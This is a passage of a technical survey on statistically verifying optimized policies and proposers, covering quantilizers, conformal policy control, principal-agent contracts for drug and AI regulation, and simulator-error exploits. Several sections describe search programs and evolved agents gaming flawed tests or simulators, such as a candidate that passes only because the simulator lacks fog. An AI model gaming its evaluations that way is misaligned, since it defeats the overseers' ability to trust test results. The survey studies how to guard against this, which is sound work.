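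Quantilizing whole sequences instead of single decisions restores the bound but leaves little room for improvement. To keep 100 independent decisions within an overall factor of ten, each decision can use $q = 0.977$, which discards only the worst 2.3% of actions. Another option is to assume that the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its steps, which limits the expected total to ten times the base total even if every decision uses $q = 0.1$. This assumption is reasonable for a verifier whose failures are separate events, such as crashes on different trips, but wrong for the share trader.

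A pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on AI and reasoning, objected in 2021 that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a short output, because a maximizer limited to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of output does about as well on any goal. A numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, a few times $1/q$ entries long, very likely contains an entry in the top fraction $q$, and that entry's number takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to write. In the other direction, if the base distribution picks random programs, an $n$-bit strategy has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, so a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below that finds something at least as good. Researchers at MIRI had already judged that restricting a system's output was inadequate, and the critic concluded that quantilizers were inadequate too.

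Part of the reply is that the second half of the argument depends on the base distribution. A distribution that imitates people may give a short but bizarre strategy a probability far below $2^{-n}$. If the base is random motor commands, a coffee-making robot mostly twitches and needs an astronomically small $q$ to make any coffee. The equivalence is also less damaging for a verifier than it sounds, because it means that $q$ measures the amount of search, and the table above gives the number of runs needed to cover it. The practical limit is that 20 bits at the 1% level would take over 300 million clean runs. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

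### Conformal risk control

A quantilizer's bound covers the worst case, in which all the harm comes from actions the new policy favors. Records of the reference policy often give better information about where the harm is. If the recorded failures all came from actions that the new policy avoids, the new policy is probably safer than the reference policy, and a factor of ten is far too pessimistic. As with conformal prediction for proposed designs, a verifier can estimate the new policy's failure rate by weighting each recorded case by the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the reference policy.

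Using these estimates to choose a policy is difficult because a verifier that deploys the boldest policy with an acceptable estimate favours policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance. This is the optimizer's curse applied to risk.

Conformal risk control, published by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2024, solves a simpler version of this problem. It extends conformal prediction from missed outcomes to other losses, such as the share of a patient's true diagnoses that a list leaves out. The user has a setting $\lambda$, and raising it can only lower the loss, as lengthening the list does here. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$ and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

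$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ is the largest possible loss, counted for the new case because its actual loss is not yet known. With 99 calibration cases, a largest possible loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the calibration losses may total at most 9.

The proof starts with a hypothetical tester who also knows the new case's loss and chooses $\lambda$ from all $n+1$ losses. The average loss at that $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$, and so is the new case's expected loss, because the cases are exchangeable. The real tester uses $B$ in place of the unknown loss and therefore chooses a $\lambda$ at least as high. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

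The last step fails if a higher setting can raise the loss. Suppose a program removes claims from a medical answer when its confidence in them is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of four claims is false, the loss is 25%, and a stricter threshold that removes two of the true claims raises it to 50%. Other losses don't depend on a setting. A protein either can or can't be made in the laboratory, so the only way to reduce failures is to change how often the policy proposes each protein.

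### Conformal policy control

Drew Prinster and six colleagues address both cases in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They start with a reference policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe and an optimized policy $\pi_t$ that nobody has tested. The optimized policy can come from any training method. They combine the two by clipping the likelihood ratio at a limit $\beta$:

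$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the values are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, where C fails half the time and the others never fail. The reference policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 80%, 19% and 1%, and the optimized policy takes them with probabilities 5%, 15% and 80%.

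| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 71% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 80 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 40% |

The lowest value of $\beta$ gives the reference policy and the highest gives the optimized one. Rescaling the clipped values to sum to 1 can raise a probability above $\beta$ times its reference value. At $\beta = 10$, the three clipped values add up to 0.30, and dividing by 0.30 makes C 33 times as likely as under the reference policy.

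Clipping also works only if the optimized policy gives every action some probability. A pure maximizer puts all its probability on one action and would still take that action every time after clipping and rescaling. Mixing a little of the reference policy into the optimized one solves this.

The verifier then chooses $\beta$ in these steps:

1. It sets aside recorded cases for calibration that played no part in training the optimized policy.
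2. It starts with the smallest $\beta$, which should be the safest.
3. For that $\beta$, it gives each calibration case $i$ a normalized weight $\tilde w_i$ from the likelihood ratios, and the unseen next case the largest weight $\tilde w_{\max}$ that any possible action could have.
4. It checks whether $B\,\tilde w_{\max} + \sum_i \tilde w_i\,\ell_i \le \alpha$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$.
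5. If the inequality holds, it moves to the next larger $\beta$. If it fails, it stops and uses the last value that passed.

If even the smallest value fails, the verifier uses the reference policy, which serves as the fallback.

Conformal risk control can search from the boldest setting and stop at the first one that passes. This works if the estimated risk falls steadily as the setting becomes safer. If the estimate goes up and down, the first setting to pass may have passed by chance, while some safer settings have higher estimated risk. A search from safe to bold accepts a setting only if every safer one also passes.

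The unseen case gets the largest possible weight because the policy's next action may be one that it strongly favours and the records hardly cover. Suppose the calibration weights average 1, none of the $n$ recorded cases failed, and the new policy takes some action up to $r$ times as often as the reference policy. The left-hand side in step 4 is then $r/(n+r)$. With 300 clean runs, $r$ can be at most about 3 if the limit is 1%, and 75 if it is 20%. For $r = 10$ and a limit of 1%, the verifier needs 990 clean runs, a third of what the quantilizer needs for the same factor. The quantilizer's runs bound the failure rate with 95% confidence, whereas conformal policy control limits the risk only on average.

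Searching in the safe direction does not quite remove the selection bias. The researchers construct an example of their method for adjustable losses, with three loss functions, in which the average loss is one and a half times the limit. The trouble is that changing one calibration case changes the chosen setting, in a direction that happens to suit the other cases and not the new one. Their main theorem therefore includes a term for this instability:

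$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in $\beta$ when one case replaces another. For failures, where $B = 1$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 roughly triples a strict limit of 1%, giving a guarantee of about 3%, but raises a limit of 20% only to 21.6%. For adjustable losses, the researchers show how to compensate by searching with a stricter limit, and they state that an analogous correction works for policies.

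The theorem holds even if losses in the world vary abruptly, because it only requires the agent's policy to change smoothly with $\beta$. Clipping ensures this, since raising $\beta$ by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%.

### Sampling by rejection

A language model can produce too many texts for anyone to add up all the clipped values and rescale them. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The verifier draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0(a)/\pi_t(a))$, and draws again if it rejects. In the example with $\beta = 10$, it always accepts A and B and accepts C one time in eight. It accepts 30% of draws overall, so each accepted action takes 3.3 draws on average.

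For small $\beta$, drawing from the reference policy and adjusting the acceptance rule takes fewer attempts. Either way, a stricter limit requires computing time but no retraining, so different users can apply different risk limits to the same pair of policies.

### Experiments with conformal policy control

The first experiment tests the safe-to-bold search on adjustable losses rather than on policies. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and annotations marked which claims agreed with reference answers. The method chose the confidence threshold for keeping a claim. Over 25 random splits, the share of false claims stayed at or below the limit at every level tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. One alternative applied ordinary conformal risk control after forcing each loss curve to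 be monotone, and another required a high-probability guarantee, so both were more cautious.

The second experiment tested active learning, in which a program chooses which cases to label next, on data about robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. The program favoured the cases its model was most uncertain about, and the researchers designed an artificial constraint that made those same cases likely to be infeasible. With the limit on violations set at 20%, conformal policy control kept violations at that level while prediction error fell. On some data sets, the error ended up lower than without any control, possibly because the program wasted fewer labels.

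In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test function that imitates problems in protein design. The model trained first on improvements found by a genetic algorithm and then on feedback about its own proposals. The share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80% without control, but stayed near the chosen limit with it, while scores still improved. Limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no control.

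An appendix adds a two-dimensional search with a limit of 40%. An existing constrained-optimization method exceeded that limit at all three settings tried. The controlled version stayed well below it and found solutions about as good or slightly better.

These results show that the method can control a feedback loop that would otherwise exceed its limits. But the constraints in the policy experiments were artificial, and a violation only wasted an evaluation. A limit of 20%, 40% or 60% also leaves much more room for new behaviour than the 1% in the running example. At 1%, 300 clean runs allow only a threefold departure from the reference policy, even before the stability term is included. None of these experiments tests whether such a small departure still improves performance.

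### What conformal policy control assumes

Like conformal coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. A 1% limit can be met even if 95% of calibration sets lead to a policy that never fails and 5% lead to one that fails a fifth of the time. A verifier that needs a stronger guarantee can treat the clipped policy as a committed candidate and test it on 299 fresh runs, but this requires running the new policy before approving it.

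The theorem assumes that the true risk of the reference policy is within the limit. A familiar existing system may not meet this assumption if nobody has measured its risk. The researchers reply that a user who knows little can set a loose limit that any reasonable baseline meets, but the guarantee is then loose too.

As with weighted prediction intervals, the verifier must know the likelihoods under both policies, and the guarantee is only approximate if they are estimated. A language model can compute the probability of any text, but records of human drivers or doctors don't include the probabilities of their actions. The researchers also assume that the circumstances keep coming from the same distribution, because the weights correct only for changes in the policy.

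When the method runs for several rounds, the data come from several earlier clipped policies, and the exact weights again take too long to compute. The researchers treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions. If the sample misses an action with a higher weight, the check in step 4 is too lenient. In the first round, a verifier could avoid relying on the sampled maximum, because no clipped ratio can exceed $\beta$ divided by the sum of the clipped values.

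### Limiting harm relative to no treatment

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies a narrower kind of policy, a rule that decides who receives a treatment. The reference policy is to treat nobody. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximizes the average outcome would treat everyone and leave 40% worse off.

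Their method, published in September 2026, limits the probability of harming the next person. Write $Y(1)$ for the person's outcome with treatment, $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it, and $\hat\pi(X)$ for the decision based on the person's features $X$, with 1 meaning treatment. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y(1) < Y(0) \text{ and } \hat\pi(X) = 1\big) \le \alpha.$$

Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so even the past data don't show who was harmed. Jin and Egami consider outcomes that are either good or bad, so harm means a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it. A treated person's outcome shows whether the first condition holds, and an untreated person's shows whether the second does. Counting everyone who meets one condition can only overstate the harm. If 10% of people with certain features do badly when treated and 50% do well untreated, the treatment harms at most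 10% of them, and the treated group gives the tighter limit. The method calibrates on whichever group gives the tighter limit, using the condition observed in that group as a stand-in for harm.

The method then computes a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would harm the new person and treats only if the p-value is at most $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ is fixed in advance, the method doesn't need to search for the least restrictive rule that looks safe.

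In a randomized experiment, the guarantee is exact for any sample size and requires neither a stability term nor an accurate outcome model. It requires that the new person comes from the same population as the experiment and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Without randomization, the analyst must also assume that the recorded features account for every reason treated and untreated people differ. The guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the analyst estimates either the probability of treatment or the outcomes well.

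The limit is on harm as a share of everyone who arrives, including people the rule doesn't treat, so with $\alpha = 1\%$, a rule that treats only 2% of people could harm half of those it treats. Because treating a random 1% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, Jin and Egami also study how much good their rule does. They prove that, with accurate outcome models and large samples, it achieves the best average outcome possible for a rule that must stay within the limit however people's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

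## Proposers who know more than the tester and gain from passing

A test with a 5% false-pass rate passes one bad candidate in twenty. The share of bad candidates among the approved ones is a different number, because it also depends on what proposers submit. Let $\pi$ be the share of submissions that are good, $\alpha$ the chance that a bad one passes, and $\beta$ the chance that a good one passes, which statisticians call the test's power. The share of bad candidates among approvals is then

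$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,\beta}.$$

The table gives the results of 10,000 submissions when $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 80%.

| Good submissions | Bad candidates approved | Good candidates approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 4,000 | 6% |
| 10% | 450 | 800 | 36% |
| 1% | 495 | 80 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 8 | 98% |

The 300-run test has the same problem. Suppose good candidates fail 0.1% of runs and bad ones fail 1%. If one submission in a hundred is good, 87% of the approved candidates are bad. Requiring 834 clean runs would lower that to 5%, but good candidates would then pass 43% of the time instead of 74%. To choose such a length, the tester must know the share of good submissions, but proposers decide that share, partly in response to the test.

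### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models this with a drug company (the agent) that knows whether its drug works and a regulator (the principal) that doesn't. A clinical trial costs the company $10 million and has the error rates in the table above. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug gets back 5% of that on average, or $5 million, so it loses money by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gets back $50 million on average, a profit of $40 million.

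A useless drug is worth submitting when $\alpha R > C$, where $R$ is the value of approval and $C$ is the cost of the trial. At $\alpha = 5\%$, approval must be worth more than 20 times the trial's cost. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and all of them are submitted, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. A test that passes only 0.5% of useless drugs would make submitting them unprofitable again, even if approval is worth $1 billion.

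Bates and colleagues apply this calculation to three simplified versions of the rules at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assume that a company trying to pass off a placebo would choose cheap trials, and put the total cost at $50 million.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $10 billion | Value of approval at which a placebo breaks even |
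|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$44 million | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $0 | $10 billion |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | $444 million | $1 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, and the FDA's discretion, all of which make a placebo less profitable than the table suggests.

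### A contract that bad proposers can't profit from

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the fixed prize for passing with a limit on profit that depends on the evidence. They call the arrangement a statistical contract:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of licence functions, and the company picks one, $f$.
2. The company pays $C$ for the trial.
3. The trial produces evidence $Z$.
4. The company may earn a profit of up to $f(Z)$ from the drug.

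The regulator includes a function on the menu only if the average of $f(Z)$ is at most $C$ for every useless drug, so a company that knows its drug is useless can't expect to recover more than the cost of the trial, whichever licence it picks.

The ratio $f(Z)/C$ is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless, so by definition it is an e-value. Conversely, if $f(Z)/C$ averages more than 1 for some useless drug, the company that owns that drug expects a profit, so the licence is not permitted. The permitted licences are therefore exactly the e-values multiplied by $C$. In the betting game behind e-values, the company stakes the cost of the trial, and the odds are fair or worse if its drug is useless.

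The same contract works for the 300-run test if "useless" means a failure rate of 1% or more. A graded licence, based on the cautious bet from the betting test, pays $15.1C$ after 300 clean runs, $1.5C$ if one run fails and $0.15C$ if two fail. An all-or-nothing licence pays $20.4C$ after 300 clean runs and nothing otherwise. A proposer whose candidate fails 1% of the time expects exactly $C$ from either licence, so it gains nothing by entering. A proposer whose candidate fails 0.1% of the time expects $11.5C$ from the graded licence and $15.1C$ from the all-or-nothing one.

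Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind are the best choice for a regulator who doesn't know how many useless drugs companies have in reserve. In the worst case, nearly all drugs are useless, and any contract that makes useless drugs profitable does more harm than good. A contract that keeps them out never does worse than having no approvals. Among these contracts, the menu of all permitted licences attracts the most companies with effective drugs. It is also the best for society if a drug's benefit grows in proportion to the licensed profit.

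Instead of writing out this infinite menu, the regulator can ask the company to propose a licence and then check that the average for useless drugs is at most $C$, much as a proof checker verifies a proof from an untrusted source.

If a company wants the highest expected profit and can earn at most $R$ from its drug, its best licence allows it to earn up to $R$ when the evidence passes a threshold and nothing otherwise. The threshold is set so that a useless drug passes with probability $C/R$, where $C$ is the trial's cost. A company with a market worth 5 times the trial's cost therefore chooses a test that a useless drug passes 20% of the time, and one with a market worth 50 times the cost chooses a test that it passes 2% of the time. The regulator doesn't need to know $R$, because a company that pretends to have a larger market gets a stricter test and a profit limit that it can't reach.

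Companies that dislike risk find the contract less attractive, so useless drugs still stay out, but some effective ones may too. The profit limit would also change current practice, since the FDA doesn't cap profits. A regulator without the power to cap profits has to set the threshold itself, which requires an estimate of $R$.

### Companies that aren't sure

Companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, give each company a private probability $q$ that its drug is useless. A company that cares only about expected profit enters if $[q\alpha + (1-q)\beta]R \ge C$, or equivalently

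$$q \le \frac{\beta - C/R}{\beta - \alpha}.$$

The regulator can therefore infer from a company's decision to enter that $q$ is no higher than this limit. With the 5% test, 80% power and approval worth ten times the trial's cost, the limit is 93%. If every company that enters is at the limit, 47% of approved drugs are useless. Yet a company that knew its drug was useless would stay out, because approval is worth less than 20 times the trial's cost.

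A test that deters companies from submitting drugs they know are useless can thus still approve many useless drugs, because companies that see a small chance their drug works find the gamble worthwhile. Shi and colleagues prove that their bound can't be improved without more information about the companies, since some mix of companies reaches it. To keep the useless share of approvals below 5% in this example, whatever the test's power, the regulator would need a test level of about 0.55%, compared with the 10% that only just deters companies that know their drugs are useless.

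Risk aversion lowers the bound, because a risk-averse company needs more confidence before it pays for a trial. If a trial costs $200 million and an effective drug is worth $25 billion, then under the one-trial rule at most 39% of approved drugs are useless if companies are risk-neutral, and at most 23% if they are highly risk-averse. With two successful trials and a drug worth $1 billion, the bound is about 0.25%. These bounds assume the worst mix of companies, so the actual shares may be much lower.

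### Choosing the size of the trial

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let companies choose the number of patients as well, at a cost per patient. They also count the harm from effective drugs that never reach the market. They prove that a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even at some critical test level. Below that level, no company with a worse drug enters, so the regulator approves no bad drugs, and making the test stricter only keeps out good ones. Above it, bad approvals increase as the test gets looser. The best level is therefore never below the critical one.

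Using public figures on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, Hossain and colleagues find that the usual 5% level is close to the critical level for a drug with roughly the median revenue of its type. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%. In their model, a 5% test therefore discourages effective drugs with small markets without preventing any bad approvals.

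This conclusion depends heavily on which costs count. Their median fixed cost for a cancer drug, about $650 million, includes research and development. A company that discovers after the research that its drug is useless has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trial affects its decision. If the trial costs $50 million, as Bates and colleagues assume, a useless drug that would be worth $5 billion if approved breaks even at a significance level of 1%.

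Hossain and colleagues also show that making the test easier can raise the failure rate among effective drugs that enter, because companies with only slightly effective drugs start to take part. A regulator that sees only the entrants might then wrongly conclude that its test has become worse at recognising effective drugs, even though more of them are reaching the market.

### Choices that reveal what the company knows

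A regulator could do better by using a strict test for doubtful drugs and a looser one for promising ones, but companies won't volunteer that their drugs are doubtful. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, get around this with a menu of contracts, each with its own test level, entry cost and reward. Suppose the regulator offers two contracts:

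| | Entry cost | Reward for passing | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that an effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | $4 million | $10 million | 5% | 91% |
| Strict test | $1 million | $5 million | 1% | 75% |

A company that thinks its drug has a 20% chance of being useless expects a profit of $3.4 million from the loose test and $2.0 million from the strict one. A company that puts the chance at 60% expects a small loss from the loose test and a profit of $0.5 million from the strict one. The first company therefore picks the loose test and the second picks the strict one, so their choices reveal what they believe about their drugs.

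The paper proves that a well-designed menu achieves the same balance of errors as a regulator who knew every company's private probability. The menu gives companies more money than a single contract would, but the difference can be as small as the regulator likes. This requires the regulator to control the test level, reward and entry cost of each contract, and to know the test's power. If the market fixes the reward, such menus exist only for some tests and some ranges of belief.

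Asking companies how well their drugs work can go wrong even when the test is valid. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) considers a contract in which the company states its drug's effect size before the trial. A natural payment is the likelihood ratio between the stated effect and no effect, which is an e-value when the regulator knows how noisy the data are. With normally distributed data, however, any company with an effective drug expects more money from a bigger claim, so the regulator learns nothing from the claims. If the company also reports the noise level, it can make a useless drug profitable by understating the noise. Ramdas constructs contracts in which the true effect is always the most profitable claim, even when the company doesn't know the noise level. Ramdas assumes that the company maximizes expected money, pays a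 fixed entry cost and can't manipulate the trial.

### Trials that pay along the way

Many trials run for years, and a company may stop when the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to this case. If the company receives its whole reward at the end, useless drugs are unprofitable under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by $C$ is an e-process. An e-process is a running score that is an e-value no matter when the company stops.

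The regulator can also release payments as evidence builds up. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and the company may earn $50 million when the score first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, a useless drug reaches those scores with probability at most 1/10 and 1/100. A company with a useless drug therefore expects at most $5 million from each payment, and the total of $10 million is no more than the entry cost.

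The company in this model pays once to enter and nothing for further rounds. In Bates and colleagues' own version for repeated trials, the company pays for every round, but the number of rounds is limited in advance.

### Companies that sell AI models

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the contracts to providers of AI models. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, and the evidence is the model's performance on test data. Singh et al. prove that a regulator can deter every provider that breaks a rule and keep every provider that obeys it in the market only if the set of rule-breaking results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two rule-breaking models also breaks the rule.

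Suppose the rule allows a failure rate of at most 5% for each of two groups of users. One model fails 8% of the first group and none of the second, and another model does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that picks between them at random for each user fails only 4% of each group and obeys it. The expected licence for the mixture is the average of the expected licences for the two models, so if the mixture makes a profit, at least one of the models does too. The regulator therefore has to admit a rule-breaker or turn away a provider that obeys the rule.

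A limit on the overall failure rate, like the 1% in the running case, doesn't have this problem, because mixing two models that fail too often gives another model that fails too often. Rules with several separate requirements usually have this problem.

### When the proposer is a program

All of these contracts rely on a proposer that pays to enter and stays out when entry is unprofitable. A search program often pays nothing to enter. If $C$ is zero, any candidate with some chance of passing is worth submitting, however strict the test. A charge or a limit on attempts could take the place of the trial's cost, but this is an inference, because none of these papers treats a program as the proposer.

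A charge per submission could be an amount of computing time or a deduction from the program's training reward. Suppose an approval earns 1,000 points. In the 300-run test, a candidate with a failure rate of 1% earns 49 points on average and one with a failure rate of 0.1% earns 741, so a charge of 50 points makes submitting the first a net loss but not the second. This works only if the program can tell its good candidates from its bad ones and adjusts what it submits in response to the points.

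*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a charge for a related purpose. The database's users pay for each question about a data set, and the proceeds buy fresh samples. This keeps the answers valid however the user comes up with the questions, even if the user doesn't care about the price. The total cost of $M$ questions grows only like $\log M$ if the user fixes them in advance, and like $\sqrt M$ if the user might be adapting to the answers.

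If the program has more candidates than allowed attempts, each attempt is valuable because a bad submission takes the place of a better one. If it has only bad candidates, it loses nothing by using every attempt. The error budget over attempts keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less whatever the program's motives, but it doesn't determine the share of approvals that are bad.

A moderate charge won't deter a proposer that badly wants one particular action approved, just as testing a placebo worth $100 billion if approved is profitable even under the two-trial rule. Charges also don't help against a proposer that knows about a gap in the test. The candidate that fails only in fog, which the simulator never produces, earns as much as a good one, so any charge low enough to admit good candidates will admit it too.

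## When the simulator or the test conditions differ from real use

Every test so far puts an upper limit on the failure rate in the situations that the verifier samples. When those situations come from a simulator, the limit applies only to the simulated failure rate. Suppose a candidate completes 300 simulated runs without failing, and then 30,000 more. The 95% limit on its simulated failure rate drops from 1% to 0.01%. Its real failure rate could still be 50%, because if the simulator has the wrong value for road friction, every run uses that value.

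### Noise and simulator error

Write $\mu$ for a candidate's average score in real use, $s$ for the average it would reach in unlimited simulated runs, and $V$ for its average over the runs that the verifier made. The gap between tested and real performance then has two parts:

$$V-\mu = \underbrace{(V-s)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(s-\mu)}_{\text{simulator error}}.$$

Extra runs reduce the noise, and fresh runs of a committed candidate remove the optimizer's curse that the noise causes. Neither changes $s$, so the simulator error stays the same.

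Search inflates both parts. Suppose the candidates' real scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the simulator's error has an independent standard deviation of 3 points and averages zero over all candidates, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 30 points. If everything follows a normal distribution, the top scorer's average lead over a typical candidate breaks down as follows, in points:

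| Candidates searched | Runs per candidate | Lead in the test | Real lead | Simulator error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 300 | 25.7 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 30,000 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 |

Using a hundred times as many runs almost eliminates the noise but slightly increases the simulator error, because more precise scores make it easier to find the candidates that score too high in the simulator. Searching more candidates increases the simulator error much more, from 2.8 points with 10 candidates to 8.7 with a million.

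Normally distributed errors are a mild case. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a simulator bug, so that it never fails in the simulator but always fails in reality. A random search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding such a candidate, and a search through 50,000 has a 99% chance. The candidate then ties for first place, and more simulated runs will not reveal the problem because it passes them all.

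A simulator's largest error matters more than its typical one. Carey shows that if no candidate's real score is more than $c$ points below its simulated score, the same is true of the top scorer, however long the search runs. In that setting, either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. But comparing a simulator with reality on ordinary cases gives evidence only about its typical error.

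### Searches that found simulator errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who improve programs or simulated creatures by repeated variation and selection. Karl Sims selected creatures for swimming speed, and some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts because the simulator's approximation of motion accumulated errors during fast movement. When he selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

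In a later simulator for soft robots, the length of each time step depended on the robot's number of cells. Tiny robots got long steps, so their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out, and the robots drifted by vibrating. In 1997 Robert Feldt used the same kind of search to design brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The winning programs applied forces so large that the stored number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero.

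Patching a known error doesn't remove the others. One team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and found one with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists working with the team corrected their model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Sims's creatures, however, evolved realistic movements after he fixed the bugs in his simulator.

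Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the stories show that such failures happen but not how often. Anyone who watched the results could also see that something was wrong, whereas a controller that scores two points higher because the simulated friction is slightly inaccurate looks normal.

Testing only in ordinary conditions can mislead even when there is no bug. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested control policies for robot arms. The best policy at grasping a specified part of an object succeeded 80% of the time in normal conditions and 15% under a severe change of lighting. On another task, two policies performed about equally in normal conditions, succeeding 85% and 79% of the time, but under severe lighting changes one succeeded 83% of the time and the other 11%.

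### Testing in simulators the proposer hasn't seen

A designer who doesn't know a robot's exact masses, friction and time delays can draw them at random, build a simulator from each draw, and train a policy to do well on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far such training overstates performance. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the average return of policy $\theta$ in simulator $\xi$. With $n$ sampled simulators, the simulation optimization bias is

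$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The first term is the best average score on the sampled simulators, and the second is the best average any policy could reach over all possible simulators. The bias is never negative, by the same argument as for the optimizer's curse. It shrinks as $n$ grows because it is harder for a policy to fit the peculiarities of many simulators at once.

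Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how far a policy falls short of the best one:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate in each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
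4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the average difference. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise start again with more simulators.

The reference policies were trained on the same simulators used for the comparison, so the estimate tends to overstate the candidate's shortfall. The safety margin from this overestimate depends on training the reference policies well, since a poor one can hide a real shortfall.

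Muratore and colleagues tried the method on two real machines, a tilting plate that centres a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on one simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the plate and in every trial with the cart. Policies trained on many randomized simulators mostly worked on the real machines without further training. An older method that randomizes the simulators but doesn't estimate the gap also mostly worked, so the results are better evidence for varying the simulator than for estimating the gap.

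The guarantee covers only simulators drawn from the same distribution. If the real machine has a flexible joint that no simulator includes, every simulator has the same error. A verifier can reduce this risk by testing in a simulator that someone else built. In the example above, the winner among a million candidates leads by 24.3 points in the first simulator. In a second simulator with independent errors, it would lead by 15.6 on average, which is its real lead. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would lead by 19.9 on average in the second, which is still 4.4 too high. The verifier also has to keep the second simulator's scores secret, or the proposer can fit its candidates to that simulator too.

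### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Real trials have no simulator error, but they are slow and expensive. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that it takes about 100 real trials to measure one success rate to within 10 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. Let $f(X)$ be the simulated result in situation $X$ and $Y$ the real one. The tester runs $N$ simulations, and also tries $n$ randomly chosen situations both in reality and in the simulator. The estimate is

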